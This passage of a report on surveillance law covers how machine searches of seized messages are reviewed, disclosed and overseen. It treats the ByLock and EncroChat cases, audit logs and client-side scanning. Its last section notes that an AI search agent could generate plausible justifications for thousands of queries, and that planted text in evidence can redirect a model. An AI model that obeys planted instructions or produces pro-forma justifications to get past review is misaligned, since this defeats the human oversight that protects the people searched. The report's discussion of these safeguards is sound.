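Traders have less privacy at work than almost anyone else this report covers. The EU's MiFID II directive requires investment firms to record phone calls about trades and keep them, along with electronic messages, for five years, or seven if the regulator asks. Firms must also check the recordings periodically. Traders know about the recording and the checks, but a recorded line can also pick up a client's gossip or a call about a sick child.

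The foreign exchange scandal shows why regulators want the recordings. Traders at competing banks shared confidential information about client orders in chat rooms, one of them known as "the Cartel". In November 2014 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined five banks £1.1 billion for failing to control such conduct. The messages were in the banks' own systems. A keyword search for "collusion" would have found little, but a model could look for traders at rival banks discussing client orders shortly before the daily benchmark rate was set.

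Such a model would find conversations for a person to examine, but it could not settle whether they were criminal. In 2018 a New York jury read the chats of three members of the Cartel and acquitted all three. Monitoring also encourages people to move their conversations to channels that are not monitored. In December 2021 American regulators fined JPMorgan $200 million because employees had discussed business on personal phones and the bank had not kept the messages.

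### Thirty million documents from Rolls-Royce

In a company investigation, the search may cover the email of thousands of employees, most of whom did nothing wrong and had no say in whether their employer handed it over. The UK's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) received an estimated 30 million documents from Rolls-Royce during a bribery investigation, according to Legal Futures' *Bad news for barristers*. Some were likely to contain *privileged* material, confidential communications between lawyers and clients, which investigators may not normally read. The SFO had previously paid independent barristers to find and remove such material.

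The SFO used RAVN, a document-analysis tool, for this case with the agreement of lawyers on both sides. The barristers had been reviewing 3,000 documents a day and RAVN processed 600,000, according to Best Practice AI's *Serious Fraud Office reduced lawyer workload by 80% by automating document classification*. At those rates, the whole collection would have taken the barristers 27 years and RAVN 50 days. The SFO's claim that the tool was 2,000 times faster than a human lawyer fits these figures if about ten barristers were sharing the work.

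Rolls-Royce agreed to pay £497 million in January 2017. Two years later the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) closed its investigation of individuals without charging anyone. In 2018 the SFO introduced a different system, OpenText's Axcelerate, for all its new cases, according to its *AI powered 'Robo-Lawyer' helps step up the SFO's fight against economic crime* (2018).

This use of machine learning protected people because the tool looked for documents to keep away from investigators. The SFO says that AI makes fewer errors than lawyers working alone, which is plausible for such a repetitive task. But if 300,000 of the 30 million documents were privileged and a tool missed 2% of those, investigators could open 6,000 documents they should never see. Barristers could check a sample of the documents the tool had cleared, paying extra attention to messages that name a law firm. When software searches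 for evidence, the risk is instead that it overlooks a document that would help the defence.

Lawyers also have partial protection at the reporting stage. Under the 2024 regulation, they generally do not have to report what they learn while assessing a client's legal position or representing the client in court. The exemption does not apply if the lawyer takes part in the laundering or knows that the client wants the advice for that purpose. It also does not cover the client's bank, which still sees each payment to the law firm and may report it.

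## Can a defendant challenge what the machine found?

By the time a case reaches court, the police have chosen the data, the software and the searches, and the defendant usually sees only the messages those searches returned. European courts require that defendants have a real chance to contest such evidence, but they have said much less about what the police must disclose to make that possible.

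### Forty messages out of 10,000

Suppose police charge Rico, the mechanic in Section 2's invented network, with storing cocaine in his garage. They hold 10,000 messages from his phone. A classifier trained on drug dealers' chats flagged 40 of them, and a detective put those 40 in the case file. One reads "20 arrive Thursday, cash, leave the back door open," which Rico says was about brake discs he was buying.

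The defendant's lawyer needs the raw data, meaning the messages as police first obtained them, before any software sorted or translated them. An expert can then check whether a parser lost a reply or recorded the wrong time. If the police computed a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of a file changes, the expert can also confirm that nobody has edited the copy since, though the hash can't show what happened to the data before then.

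The lawyer also needs a log of the search, with the model's version, its threshold and every other query the police ran. The court should know if the detective searched Rico's messages for "cocaine", "kilo" and the local slang for both, and found nothing.

Even a low error rate could account for all the flags. The model flagged 40 of 10,000 messages, or 0.4%. If it wrongly flags 0.4% of innocent messages, it would also flag about 40 of 10,000 messages on an honest mechanic's phone. The lawyer needs the error rate for messages like Rico's, because a rate measured on general conversation may not apply to a garage, where people talk about deliveries, quantities and cash all day.

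A prosecutor can reply that the messages are the evidence, whatever the model's score, and that judges can read 40 messages for themselves. This is a good reply if a message says "two kilos of cocaine", but it is much weaker when the meaning depends on context, which may lie in the 9,960 messages that the detective never opened. The model ranked messages by how much they resembled drug talk, so an invoice for 20 brake discs would be near the bottom, and a message in which Rico turns down a job might be too.

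At ten seconds each, reading the remaining messages would take about 28 hours, which a defence team can manage. For a single phone, the police can hand over everything. Disclosure is harder for a hacked network, because a message that clears Rico may be in someone else's account. Bas might have told Vos, for example, that the mechanic knew nothing. To find that message, Rico's lawyer would have to search the messages of thousands of people who have nothing to do with the case.

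The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar problem in *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), brought by men convicted of financial crimes at the bank Kaupthing. Investigators had used software to tag possibly relevant documents in a huge seized collection, then picked the case file from the tagged documents. The judges thought that the defence should in principle have been able to search the tagged documents, and that letting the defence help set the search criteria would be an important safeguard. They found no violation on this point, largely because the defendants had never asked a court to order access, so Rico's lawyer should ask for access early and in writing.

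### ByLock

The largest test of such evidence so far comes from Türkiye. ByLock was an encrypted messaging app available in Apple's and Google's app stores. The Turkish authorities say that members of the Gülen movement, a religious movement they blame for the attempted coup of July 2016, used it as a secret channel. The movement denies taking part in the coup. Türkiye's intelligence agency obtained data from the app's main server, and investigators used it to identify the users. According to a later judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, the authorities and courts considered proof of use enough by itself to convict someone of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation.

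The list of ByLock users contained mistakes. In December 2017 prosecutors in Ankara announced that 11,480 phone numbers belonged to people whom other apps had redirected to ByLock's servers without their knowledge. These mistakes could be found only by examining the underlying connection records, not from the list itself.

A Turkish court sentenced Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a former teacher, to more than six years in prison. According to the European Court of Human Rights, it relied on his alleged use of ByLock, his Bank Asya account, and his membership of a trade union and an association that the authorities linked to the movement. The European court's *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023) sets out its Grand Chamber's ruling of September 2023. The judges held by 11 votes to 6 that Türkiye had breached the rule against punishment without law, by 16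 to 1 that the trial was unfair, and unanimously that Türkiye had breached freedom of association.

The rule against punishment without law applied because Turkish courts had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of the crime, without establishing that Yalçınkaya knew what the organisation was and meant to join it. The trial was unfair partly because the courts neither explained why he could not have the raw data about him nor dealt with his request to have it independently examined.

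The judges did not reject this kind of evidence altogether. *Rethinking Procedural Safeguards in the Digital Age* (Bachmaier, 2026) quotes their view that proof of someone using a system built for a criminal organisation "may be very important in the fight against organised crime". They also held that a state may restrict the right to see the sources of evidence if other safeguards make up for the loss. Under the ruling, police can investigate someone for using an unusual app, but a conviction still requires proof of each element of the crime. The same reasoning should apply to a classifier's score.

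About 8,500 similar applications were pending in Strasbourg at the time, and the authorities had identified around 100,000 ByLock users, according to the legal blog Strasbourg Observers. The court has since decided them in large groups. *From Evidence to Assumption*, a legal analysis published by Völkerrechtsblog (2026), says that three judgments covering 2,420 applicants exposed "an automated regime of collective punishment". By June 2026 the court had found violations for 3,554 people, according to *ECtHR faults Turkey in 893 more cases over systemic flaws* by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, a rights group founded by exiled Turkish journalists. On 29 September it found violations for another 947, bringing the total to 4,501, according to Samanyolu Haber's *AİHM’den Türkiye aleyhine emsal karar* (2026) ("Precedent-setting Strasbourg ruling against Türkiye"). In the June cases the court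 awarded no damages and said that a retrial would usually be the best remedy.

### What Türkiye has done since

A court in Kayseri convicted Yalçınkaya again at his retrial in September 2024, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish court again convicts teacher of terrorism* (2024). Türkiye's justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, had responded to the Strasbourg judgment by questioning the European court's impartiality and promising to keep fighting terrorism under domestic law and international obligations, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye criticizes ECtHR for overstepping authority in FETÖ ruling*.

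Governments of the other Council of Europe member states supervise whether Türkiye complies. In *H46-41 Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye (Application No. 15669/20)* (2025), their representatives welcomed examples of Turkish courts, particularly the Court of Cassation, applying the proper test. They asked for more examples from trial courts, and for measures that would save the European Court of Human Rights from having to issue thousands of repeat judgments. Türkiye's reply is due by the end of June 2026.

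Türkiye's Constitutional Court has since ruled both for and against people convicted over ByLock. In February 2026 it found that a trial court had violated the fair-trial rights of Ramazan Çakır, another teacher, by not explaining how his alleged use of ByLock proved membership. Courts must show intent and a concrete contribution to the organisation, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s Constitutional Court faults Gülen-linked conviction based mainly on ByLock app use*. But in June the Constitutional Court unanimously rejected a complaint by Derya Baş, who denied using the app and disputed the data. The court cited messages attributed to her about attending gatherings, collecting donations and arranging newspaper subscriptions, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s top court rejects rights violation claim in ByLock conviction*.

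Messages are better evidence than a name on a list of users. But Baş disputed that the data was hers, and newspaper subscriptions do not show that someone knew of any plan for violence. In May 2026, the European Court of Human Rights found in *Yasak v. Türkiye* that a man's earlier lawful work in the movement's educational network did not prove he knew of such a plan.

### EncroChat after the 2024 ruling

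The CJEU ruled on EncroChat on 30 April 2024, in a drug case from Berlin. According to its press release *EncroChat*, German prosecutors could request messages that France already held, but only if they could make a similar request within Germany. The request did not have to meet the stricter conditions for intercepting the messages, but a court had to be able to review afterwards whether the authorities had respected the users' rights.

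The CJEU also held that a state hacking phones on another state's territory must notify that state, which can object if its own law would not allow the measure in a similar case. This duty protects the phones' users as well as the other state's sovereignty. Christian Lödden, a German defence lawyer, said the ruling put it "on paper" that France had broken the law, according to Computer Weekly's *Germany European Court of Justice ruling on EncroChat*.

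The most useful rule for defendants is that national courts must disregard evidence at trial if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. The second condition will often be easy to meet. Sundberg (2025), writing in a Swedish law journal, notes that data from encrypted phone services has been important or decisive in many cases. Most disputes will therefore be about what counts as commenting effectively.

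Bachmaier thinks this goes further than the ByLock judgment, because the CJEU requires courts to exclude the evidence while Strasbourg asks whether other safeguards made up for the missing access. She lists questions the ruling leaves open, including whether the defence has a right to the raw data and whether the state must reveal which AI tool it used to collect, process and filter messages. A judge could say that Rico commented effectively because he read the 40 messages and explained the brake discs, or that he could not do so without the other 9,960, a reading that gives the word "effectively" some meaning.

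Partouche and Berthélémy point out that the CJEU leaves the integrity of the data to the court hearing the criminal case. That court may struggle to check it, since a judge in Berlin cannot order the French Gendarmerie to explain its software.

In *A.L. and E.J. v. France* (2024), two men facing prosecution in Britain complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the French operation. The court declared their applications inadmissible because they had not first used the remedies available in French courts, so it did not decide whether the hack or the secrecy around it violated their rights. Defendants outside France may therefore have to pay for a second set of proceedings there.

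National courts have mostly continued to admit the messages. The Berlin court that had put the questions to the CJEU refused to use the messages in December 2024. But Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had just declined to take up a complaint against a conviction based on EncroChat evidence, and the Federal Court of Justice still accepts such evidence. In June 2024, Italy's highest criminal court gave its reasons for admitting messages that France had obtained from encrypted phone networks. It held that the defence did not generally need the decryption algorithm, because a wrong key would produce no readable text, so a readable message must be authentic.

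The Italian argument is persuasive for an individual encrypted message, but it does not show that the collection is complete or who was holding the phone. It also does not apply to EncroChat, because French police never had to decrypt the messages.

### The case for keeping methods secret

Prosecutors have good reasons to keep some methods secret. A published hacking technique can stop working within days, once the software's maker repairs the flaw or criminals change phones. A foreign service that supplied the technique may also refuse to help again. If criminals knew which words a threat model was trained on, they could avoid those words. Police need such tools to prevent or investigate future murders.

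Courts sometimes make the prosecution choose between disclosing how a tool works and losing the evidence it produced. In 2016 a federal judge in Washington state ordered the FBI to show the defence the full code it had used to hack visitors to a child abuse website. The FBI refused, the judge excluded the evidence, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2017. The defendant no longer faced those charges, and no one learned whether the code was faulty. That is a serious drawback if a less drastic remedy exists.

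When the French state keeps a technical method secret, as it did with EncroChat, the case file must include a signed certificate that the results are genuine. In October 2022 the Court of Cassation overturned a lower court's decision in an EncroChat case because this certificate was missing. The requirement has some force, but the body that did the technical work signs the certificate itself.

A security-cleared expert could instead examine the method and report to the court. Without speaking to Rico, the expert could check whether the software planted on a phone could drop messages or record the wrong sender. This approach works poorly for questions about what a message meant. British courts sometimes appoint special advocates, cleared lawyers who see secret evidence but generally cannot discuss it with the person they represent, so such a lawyer could not ask Rico what "20" meant.

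The police could also let the defence use the same search platform. Dutch courts have allowed lawyers to search seized data on Hansken, which avoids copying a huge dataset and leaves a record of whose messages the lawyers opened. But a list of the lawyer's searches would show prosecutors how Rico plans to defend himself, so someone outside the prosecution would have to keep it. The defence also needs to choose its own search methods, because a model that misinterprets garage slang will make the same mistakes when the defence uses it. Bachmaier argues that equality between the parties requires the defence to know how police processed the data and to have software that can analyse it. Legal aid would have to pay for the time lawyers spend searching.

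Independent validation reveals the least about how the police tool works. A laboratory outside the police tests the model on labelled messages that were not used to train it, then gives the court the model's error rates without disclosing the word list. Those rates are for messages in general, so Rico's lawyer might also ask the laboratory to label a few hundred messages from garages and test the model on them.

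The strongest argument against broad secrecy is that it covers more than it needs to. How French police got into the phones may be a legitimate secret, but Rico's own messages, the query log and the model's false positive rate would not reveal it. A court could protect the hacking method completely and still order the police to disclose almost everything Rico needs to test the search.

Many defendants never challenge what the machine found. Bachmaier warns that prosecutors may confront someone with all the data and obtain a guilty plea, so that no court tests it. In England, a defendant who pleads guilty at the first opportunity usually receives a third off the sentence. If Rico expects nine years after a trial, he has to weigh a three-year reduction against the chance that a search of the other 9,960 messages would clear him, usually before he has seen those messages.

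### People who are never charged

By June 2023, at least 25,000 of the roughly 32,000 EncroChat users whose phones the French had hacked had still not been arrested. Some are unidentified criminals, and others may have done nothing wrong. Without a trial, none of them can ask a judge for the raw data, and most can do nothing until someone tells them that police have their messages.

The notification that the CJEU required in the EncroChat case goes from one government to another, and rules on telling the person affected vary. German prosecutors must inform people affected by covert measures such as phone tapping once doing so no longer endangers the investigation, and need a court's consent to delay beyond a year. Those notified have two weeks to ask a court to review the measure. In American wiretap cases, the person named in the order normally receives notice within 90 days after the tapping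 ends. For Section 702 data, the government must notify someone only if it intends to use the evidence against them in proceedings, so the Ohio cousin in Section 8 would probably never hear that an agent had searched for their name. Britain has no general duty to notify, but anyone can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases.

Even a strict duty to notify is hard to apply to a hacked network, where many users appear only under nicknames. Police would first have to find out who they are, which may intrude more than the search did. German law therefore requires such enquiries only where they are justified, given the intrusion and effort involved. The CJEU set a workable rule in its ruling on French traffic screening. If the software flags someone and officers then identify them to look more closely, the authorities must notify that person as soon as doing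 so would no longer endanger the investigation. Applied to messages, that rule would cover the people most likely to suffer from a mistake without requiring police to trace everyone else.

People who only suspect that police hold their data can ask the police whether they do. Under EU law the police may refuse to confirm it, and the person can then have the data protection authority check. The authority may answer only that it has carried out the necessary checks, but in 2023 the CJEU held that the person must be able to challenge that answer in court. The judges can consider reasons that the applicant never sees. Bachmaier mentions *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in April 2026 and which concerned an agency's refusal to provide information about mass interception. Liberty's challenge to Britain's current bulk warrants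 is still pending at the same court.

A rule on deletion can protect people who never ask for their data to be deleted. In February 2026 Türkiye's Constitutional Court annulled the main legal basis for searching phones and computers in criminal investigations, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s top court annuls digital search law over privacy safeguards* (2026). The court annulled it because it did not say what the authorities must do with personal data after copying or seizing it. The annulment takes effect on 25 February 2027, and parliament has until then to write a replacement.

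## Which technical controls and which overseers can keep a search within bounds?

People who never learn that a search covered their messages depend for protection on technical limits on officers and on checks by someone outside the agency. Agencies have evaded or neglected almost every control described here, usually in ordinary ways such as copying a file or clicking through a menu.

### Before a search runs

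*Separate storage* keeps data from one source out of searches that aren't authorized to include it. If police store hacked messages apart from their ordinary files, an officer investigating a burglary can search the files without also searching the messages. Until 2021, the FBI's systems searched data from different sources together by default. Separation also fails when staff copy data to a more convenient place, as former officials say Europol did with its "shadow systems".

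*Role-based access* limits staff to the data their jobs require. Fischer and colleagues argue that because police are exempt from much data protection law, they have a greater duty to define access clearly and enforce it in the software. Administrators are a weak point, since they often have access to everything. Edward Snowden had worked as a system administrator, and after his leaks the NSA announced that administrators would need a second person present for sensitive work.

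Role-based access also does not protect against a change in who holds the roles. Germany's federal and state domestic intelligence offices share a database, NADIS, of people they have watched or vetted. Leisegang and Biselli (2026), in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen* ("Where the CDU/CSU and SPD are expanding the intelligence reform"), report widespread worry that the far-right AfD could soon govern Saxony-Anhalt and gain access to the database.

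A *stated reason* for each query discourages personal searches and gives a reviewer something to check. At GCHQ and the FBI, drop-down menus let staff give a reason with little more than a click. In Germany, the parliamentary panel that oversees the intelligence services found that poor documentation, weak justifications and very little control had led the foreign intelligence service, the BND, to spy on politically sensitive targets, according to *Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium*, netzpolitik.org's collection of reports about the panel. A paper published by the Bundestag reports that the BND did not regularly weigh intrusion against benefit for such targets. Software could check part of the reason by rejecting any query that doesn't cite an open case to which the officer is assigned.

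*Second-person approval* stops one person from acting alone, but a colleague who wants the same result may approve anything. Britain has dealt with this since 2019 by having a separate office under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the country's surveillance watchdog, decide most non-urgent police requests for communications data in criminal cases. When someone's life is in danger, a senior officer in the force can still approve a request.

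*Filters for privileged material* keep the messages of lawyers, journalists and similar professions away from investigators. They need a definition of who is protected, which the July 2026 draft of Germany's intelligence reform struggled to provide. Under its official explanation, protection depended on what people did, not on their job title. But the explanation also treated staff of state media in the countries with the least press freedom, as ranked by Reporters Without Borders, as an arm of their governments. Mihr, Jung and Härting (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* ("Statement on the draft intelligence reform"), objected on the organisation's behalf that the ranking rates countries and cannot show whether a person is a journalist. The draft made an exception for critical journalists from those countries, but someone would still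 have to identify them. The governing parties improved the protection of such professions shortly before the vote, according to Leisegang and Biselli.

Agencies can also fail to apply the rules they have. In 2015 Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that GCHQ had unlawfully kept privileged material concerning Sami al-Saadi, a Libyan who had taken the British government to court, and ordered the agency to destroy it.

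### After the search

*Labels on machine-made inferences* keep guesses from being treated as facts. If a model decides that Rico is a money courier, as in Section 5's example, the label should record the model's version, its score and the source message. The label usually disappears when an officer types the conclusion into a report. A link back to the message is more useful because it lets the software warn everyone who relied on the inference when police correct or delete the message. Someone also has to check that the labels exist. A statement that the Bundestag published in 2021 proposed explicitly including the BND's metadata labels and log files in its overseers' inspections.

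*Deletion dates* limit how much data a later search can reach. The German cabinet's August 2026 bill set a maximum storage period of six months for the content of communications from strategic collection, the German term for bulk interception, and twelve months for traffic data, according to Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures*. An agency can keep to such limits only if it knows where all its copies are.

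In 2019 a court case brought by Liberty revealed that MI5 had kept intercepted material in a computer environment where it could not ensure that staff deleted it on time. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner called MI5's handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful" and said future warrants would depend on improvements. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that the failures dated back to 2014 and that the Home Office had not asked enough questions before ministers approved warrants, but the tribunal did not quash them.

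*Tamper-evident logs* stop an agency from quietly rewriting the record of its searches. Suppose the first entry says that officer 212 searched for Rico at 09:14. The software turns the entry into a hash, the same kind of code that shows whether a file has changed. It computes each later entry's hash from that entry's text and the previous hash. Deleting the search for Rico would then break every hash after it. The agency could recompute the whole chain, so it should send the latest hash to an outside overseer every night.

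Such a log covers only the system that keeps it, so it would miss a search run on a private copy. It is also sensitive, because it lists everyone the police are interested in. Fischer and colleagues point out that solving one ethical problem in these tools often creates another, and give privacy and accountability as examples. If a system hides names from analysts, for instance, an auditor may find it harder to work out whose messages the analysts saw.

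In the article *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent* ("Excessive, unchecked and opaque", 2026), former data protection commissioner Kelber objects that the July draft allowed less documentation and logging when Germany faces an armed attack or the threat of one. Automatic logging takes no staff time, so there is little reason to suspend it even when services need to act fast.

*Audits by sampling* are much better at finding careless habits than rare abuse. If 1% of an agency's 10,000 queries break the rules, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If one officer ran three searches on a former partner, the same sample has only about a 9% chance of including any of them. Auditors also need to look for suspicious patterns, such as an officer searching for someone who shares their address.

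Audits can catch misuse within days. In 2005, on his first day with access to the NSA's collection system, a member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. An audit found the searches four days later. But other NSA employees' misuse came to light only because they admitted it, some during lie-detector tests.

### One phone at three crime scenes

These controls all assume that the agency holds the data and must restrain itself. Cryptographers have proposed searches in which the agency never receives most of the data. In 2010 the FBI was looking for bank robbers in the American Southwest. It collected more than 150,000 phone numbers from masts near several robberies and found a phone that had been near three of the robberies. In *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (2014), Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum showed how investigators could find such a phone without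 seeing the other numbers, using *private set intersection*, which finds the items that several lists share and keeps the rest hidden.

Suppose three phone companies each hold a list of the phones near a different crime scene. For simplicity, each phone's code is a small number, and phone 2 was near all three scenes.

1. Each company chooses a secret number. The three choose 3, 5 and 7.
2. The first company "locks" each code on its list by raising it to the power of its secret number, dividing by 23 and keeping only the remainder. Phone 2 becomes 2³ = 8.
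3. It shuffles the list and passes it to the second company, which locks the values again with its own number. The third company does the same. The 8 becomes 16, then 18.
4. The other two lists go through all three companies in a different order. The order makes no difference, so phone 2 always ends up as 18.
5. The companies compare the finished lists. If the first scene had phones 2 and 3, the second 2 and 5, and the third 2 and 7, the lists contain 18 and 16, 18 and 15, and 18 and 19.
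6. Only 18 appears in all three. Each company removes its lock from that value alone, which gives 2, and the police learn one phone number.

Anyone could break this example by trying every possibility, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or an equivalent method. The protection would also fail if one agency obtained all three secret numbers, because it could then lock every phone number in the country and see which ones matched the lists. If someone submitted a false list containing every phone number, the search would return everyone who was at the other two scenes.

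An innocent person's phone can also match. If a region has a million phones and 10,000 of them were near each scene, on average one phone would appear at all three by chance, and more would if the scenes lay along the same commuter route. The method would identify someone who attended three protest marches just as well, so a judge still has to approve the choice of places.

The technique suits a precise question with an exact answer, but it helps little with a search for messages that sound like a murder plot. Software can run a model on encrypted messages, which hides them from the model's operator, but this is still very slow for large models and does not make the model's flags more accurate.

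### Secret warrants that outsiders can check

When a warrant is secret, the public cannot tell whether it existed before the search or whether the police kept to it. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Frankle, Park and colleagues proposed publishing a *commitment*, a code that makes any later change to a document detectable without revealing its content.

A judge who approves a search adds a long random number to the order, hashes the two together and publishes only the hash. Without the random number, an outsider could guess likely orders, hash each one and look for a match. When the court unseals the order years later, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody changed or backdated the order. The police can also publish a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could show, for example, that they asked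 a phone company for data on no more accounts than the judge had allowed.

This would help people who will never see the case file. But a commitment does not show that the judge had good reasons, and it does not cover a search that nobody submitted to a judge. It also works only if courts eventually unseal orders. Police could use the same method for software by publishing the hash of a model before they run it on a seized dataset. A defendant's expert could then confirm that the model the police hand over for testing is the one that flagged the messages.

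### Scanning on the phone

*Client-side scanning* moves the search to the user's phone, which checks messages or pictures before encrypting them. Supporters say it can detect serious crime without weakening encryption. In August 2021 Apple announced such a system for known images of child abuse. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, the phone would compute its *perceptual hash*, a fingerprint that hardly changes if someone resizes the picture. The system would compare the fingerprint with a list from child-protection organisations, and Apple's staff would look at an account only after about 30 matches.

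*Bugs in our Pockets*, by fourteen security researchers (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), argues that scanning every phone without suspicion is bulk interception carried out on people's own devices, and that the law should treat it as such. Scanning may go further than interception, because a phone also holds notes and photos that the owner never sent to anyone.

They also think the limits would not last. Only a policy decision would keep other material off the list, and a software update could extend the scan from pictures to text. They note that EU governments had already mentioned terrorism and organised crime alongside child abuse. Users could not check what was on the list. Criminals could study the software on their own phones and learn to evade it, while hostile states or an abusive partner might exploit it to spy on someone. The researchers accept that Apple had used some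 of the best people in the field, but conclude that it still had not produced a secure and effective design.

Ian Levy of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ replied to such criticism in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They argued that end-to-end encryption would leave companies unable to detect much of the abuse they now report, and found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations. Several child-protection groups could jointly control the list of images to be detected, to prevent a government from adding other material. Apple had planned a similar safeguard, accepting only images submitted by organisations in at least two countries.

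The reply is quite strong for known images, since two organisations can look at the same picture and agree on what it is. It is weak for the searches that police run on hacked networks. Nobody can list future murder plots, so the phone would need a classifier, and outside groups would have no list to control. Section 3's problem of rare targets would also recur on a larger scale. If a service carried a billion messages a day and its classifier wrongly flagged only 0.01% of them, it would report about 100,000 innocent messages a day.

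Within weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers extracted a version of the fingerprint software from its phones and produced two different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that this was not the final version, but abandoned the plan in December 2022.

### Who checks the agencies

Overseers differ in what they can force an agency to do, when they step in, what they can see and how well they understand the technology. The table leaves out the European Data Protection Supervisor; Section 5 covers its dispute with Europol.

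| Body | Timing | Power | Access | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Before and after | Its judges can refuse a warrant | Agencies must cooperate | Has a panel of technology advisers |
| Dutch commission for prior review (TIB) | Before | Can block an operation | The minister's request, plus answers to questions | A three-member body, mostly former judges |
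| Dutch review committee (CTIVD) | During and after | Binding on complaints and, since 2024, on some cyber operations | Direct access to the services' systems | Employs technical investigators |
| German Independent Control Council | Before and after | Can refuse approval | Disputed | Disputed |
| German data protection commissioner, before the 2026 reform | After | Can only object | Cannot go to court if refused | Broad data protection expertise |
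| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) | Mostly after | Recommendations | Classified files | Small staff |

Britain's commissioner could change MI5's behaviour because the service needed the same office to approve its next warrants.

The Dutch case shows how much oversight depends on binding powers. Dutch law gave the intelligence services up to 18 months to decide which parts of a hacked dataset were relevant, and required them to delete the rest. Instead, they declared entire datasets relevant, although most of the people in them were of no interest. In 2020 the oversight committee, the CTIVD, called this unlawful, but the services kept the data. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom then filed a complaint. The committee's decisions on complaints are binding, and in 2022 it ordered the services to destroy five datasets. A temporary law has since let the services apply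 to keep such datasets for longer, much as EU legislators did for Europol.

Germany's commissioner had far less power over the intelligence services. In late 2023 the commissioner wanted to inspect a BND file containing data obtained by hacking foreigners' devices abroad, and asked for the BND president's orders authorising the hacks. The BND refused, arguing in part that only the Independent Control Council could review those orders. The commissioner filed an objection with the Chancellery, which supervises the BND, and the Chancellery rejected it within three weeks.

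The commissioner sued and lost in March 2026. In *Klage der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit gegen den Bundesnachrichtendienst* (2026) ("Action by the federal data protection commissioner against the BND"), the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, Germany's highest administrative court, held that the law allowed the commissioner to object but not to enforce access in court. It did not decide whether the BND had been entitled to refuse. It noted that legislators had given the commissioner stronger powers over the federal police, the BKA, and could have done the same over the BND. interface's *Stärkung des BfDI für eine effektivere Nachrichtendienstkontrolle* ("Strengthening the commissioner for more effective intelligence oversight") had already criticised the commissioner's lack of power to order the services to restrict their processing of data.

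### Germany's Independent Control Council

The 2026 reform moved most of this job to the Control Council, which began work in January 2022. A panel of judges approves certain measures in advance, and a separate administrative arm checks how the BND then collects and uses the data. Wetzling (2024), in *Bedingt kontrollfähig* ("Only partly able to oversee"), found that the advance checks did not go deep enough, the oversight bodies did not cooperate enough, and the procedure for objecting to a violation was too complex and slow. At that time the council oversaw only the BND's technical surveillance and not, for example, its purchases from data brokers.

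The council's president, Josef Hoch, rejects the charge that the reform weakens oversight. His defence is the title of Rath's interview with him, *„Wirkungsvoller als die Kontrolle eines Gerichts“* (2026) ("More effective than a court's control"). A body that both approves an operation and follows it up can learn from its mistakes, which a court that sees one application at a time can rarely do.

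The commissioner's office, the BfDI (2024), warned in an open letter that the transfer would end independent data protection control of the services. Kelber writes that under the July draft, the council could do nothing if a service refused it access. It would have to send the services its inspection programme two years in advance, and ministries could block its reports, even those to the parliamentary panel. Its first public report on its new duties would appear in 2031 at the earliest. GFF adds that the council lacks the technical expertise and staff for data protection checks. According to heise online's *BfDI*, the commissioner's office has 386 employees, though only some of them work on intelligence.

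The Bundestag amended the bill before passing it, but Leisegang and Biselli report that the amendments strengthened oversight only slightly. Hoch's case would be much stronger if the council could arrive unannounced and force a service to open its files.

### An American board with one member

In the United States, the PCLOB can only make recommendations, but some have influenced policy. After it criticised the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2014, Congress ended the programme the following year. Public outcry over the Snowden leaks and a presidential review group's call for change also contributed. In 2023 the board's majority recommended requiring the surveillance court's approval for searches for Americans' messages in Section 702 data, but Congress did not adopt this.

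In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left one member and no quorum. A judge ruled that two of the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court put that decision on hold. The remaining member and the staff could still publish work but could not act as a full board. Legal access to secret files is of little use to a watchdog if a president can dismiss most of its members in a week. Britain's judicial commissioners are better protected, because the government generally cannot remove them during their term without Parliament's agreement.

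### When nobody formulates the search

Suppose a detective asks a software agent to find out who helped Vos, the man ordering a murder in Section 2's network. Overnight, the agent runs 3,000 searches that no person chose and opens the conversations of 400 people.

If an AI agent runs 3,000 searches, requiring a stated reason for each one gives almost no protection, because a language model can write 3,000 plausible reasons. Requiring a colleague to approve each search also fails, since at one minute per search the colleague would need 50 hours and would probably stop reading long before then. The reason and the approval would have to cover the whole task, including what the agent may open.

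Separate storage and role-based access still work if the database enforces them. An instruction telling the agent not to read lawyers' messages is much weaker than a database that blocks access to them, especially because text planted in the evidence can change what a model does. The agent should have its own account, with fewer rights than the detective's. Logs and deletion dates also still work, but an inspector can't read 3,000 log entries a night, so overseers will need their own software to find the ones that matter. Overseers should sample whole tasks at random, because each search in a chain may look reasonable even if the chain ends with the messages of someone's doctor.

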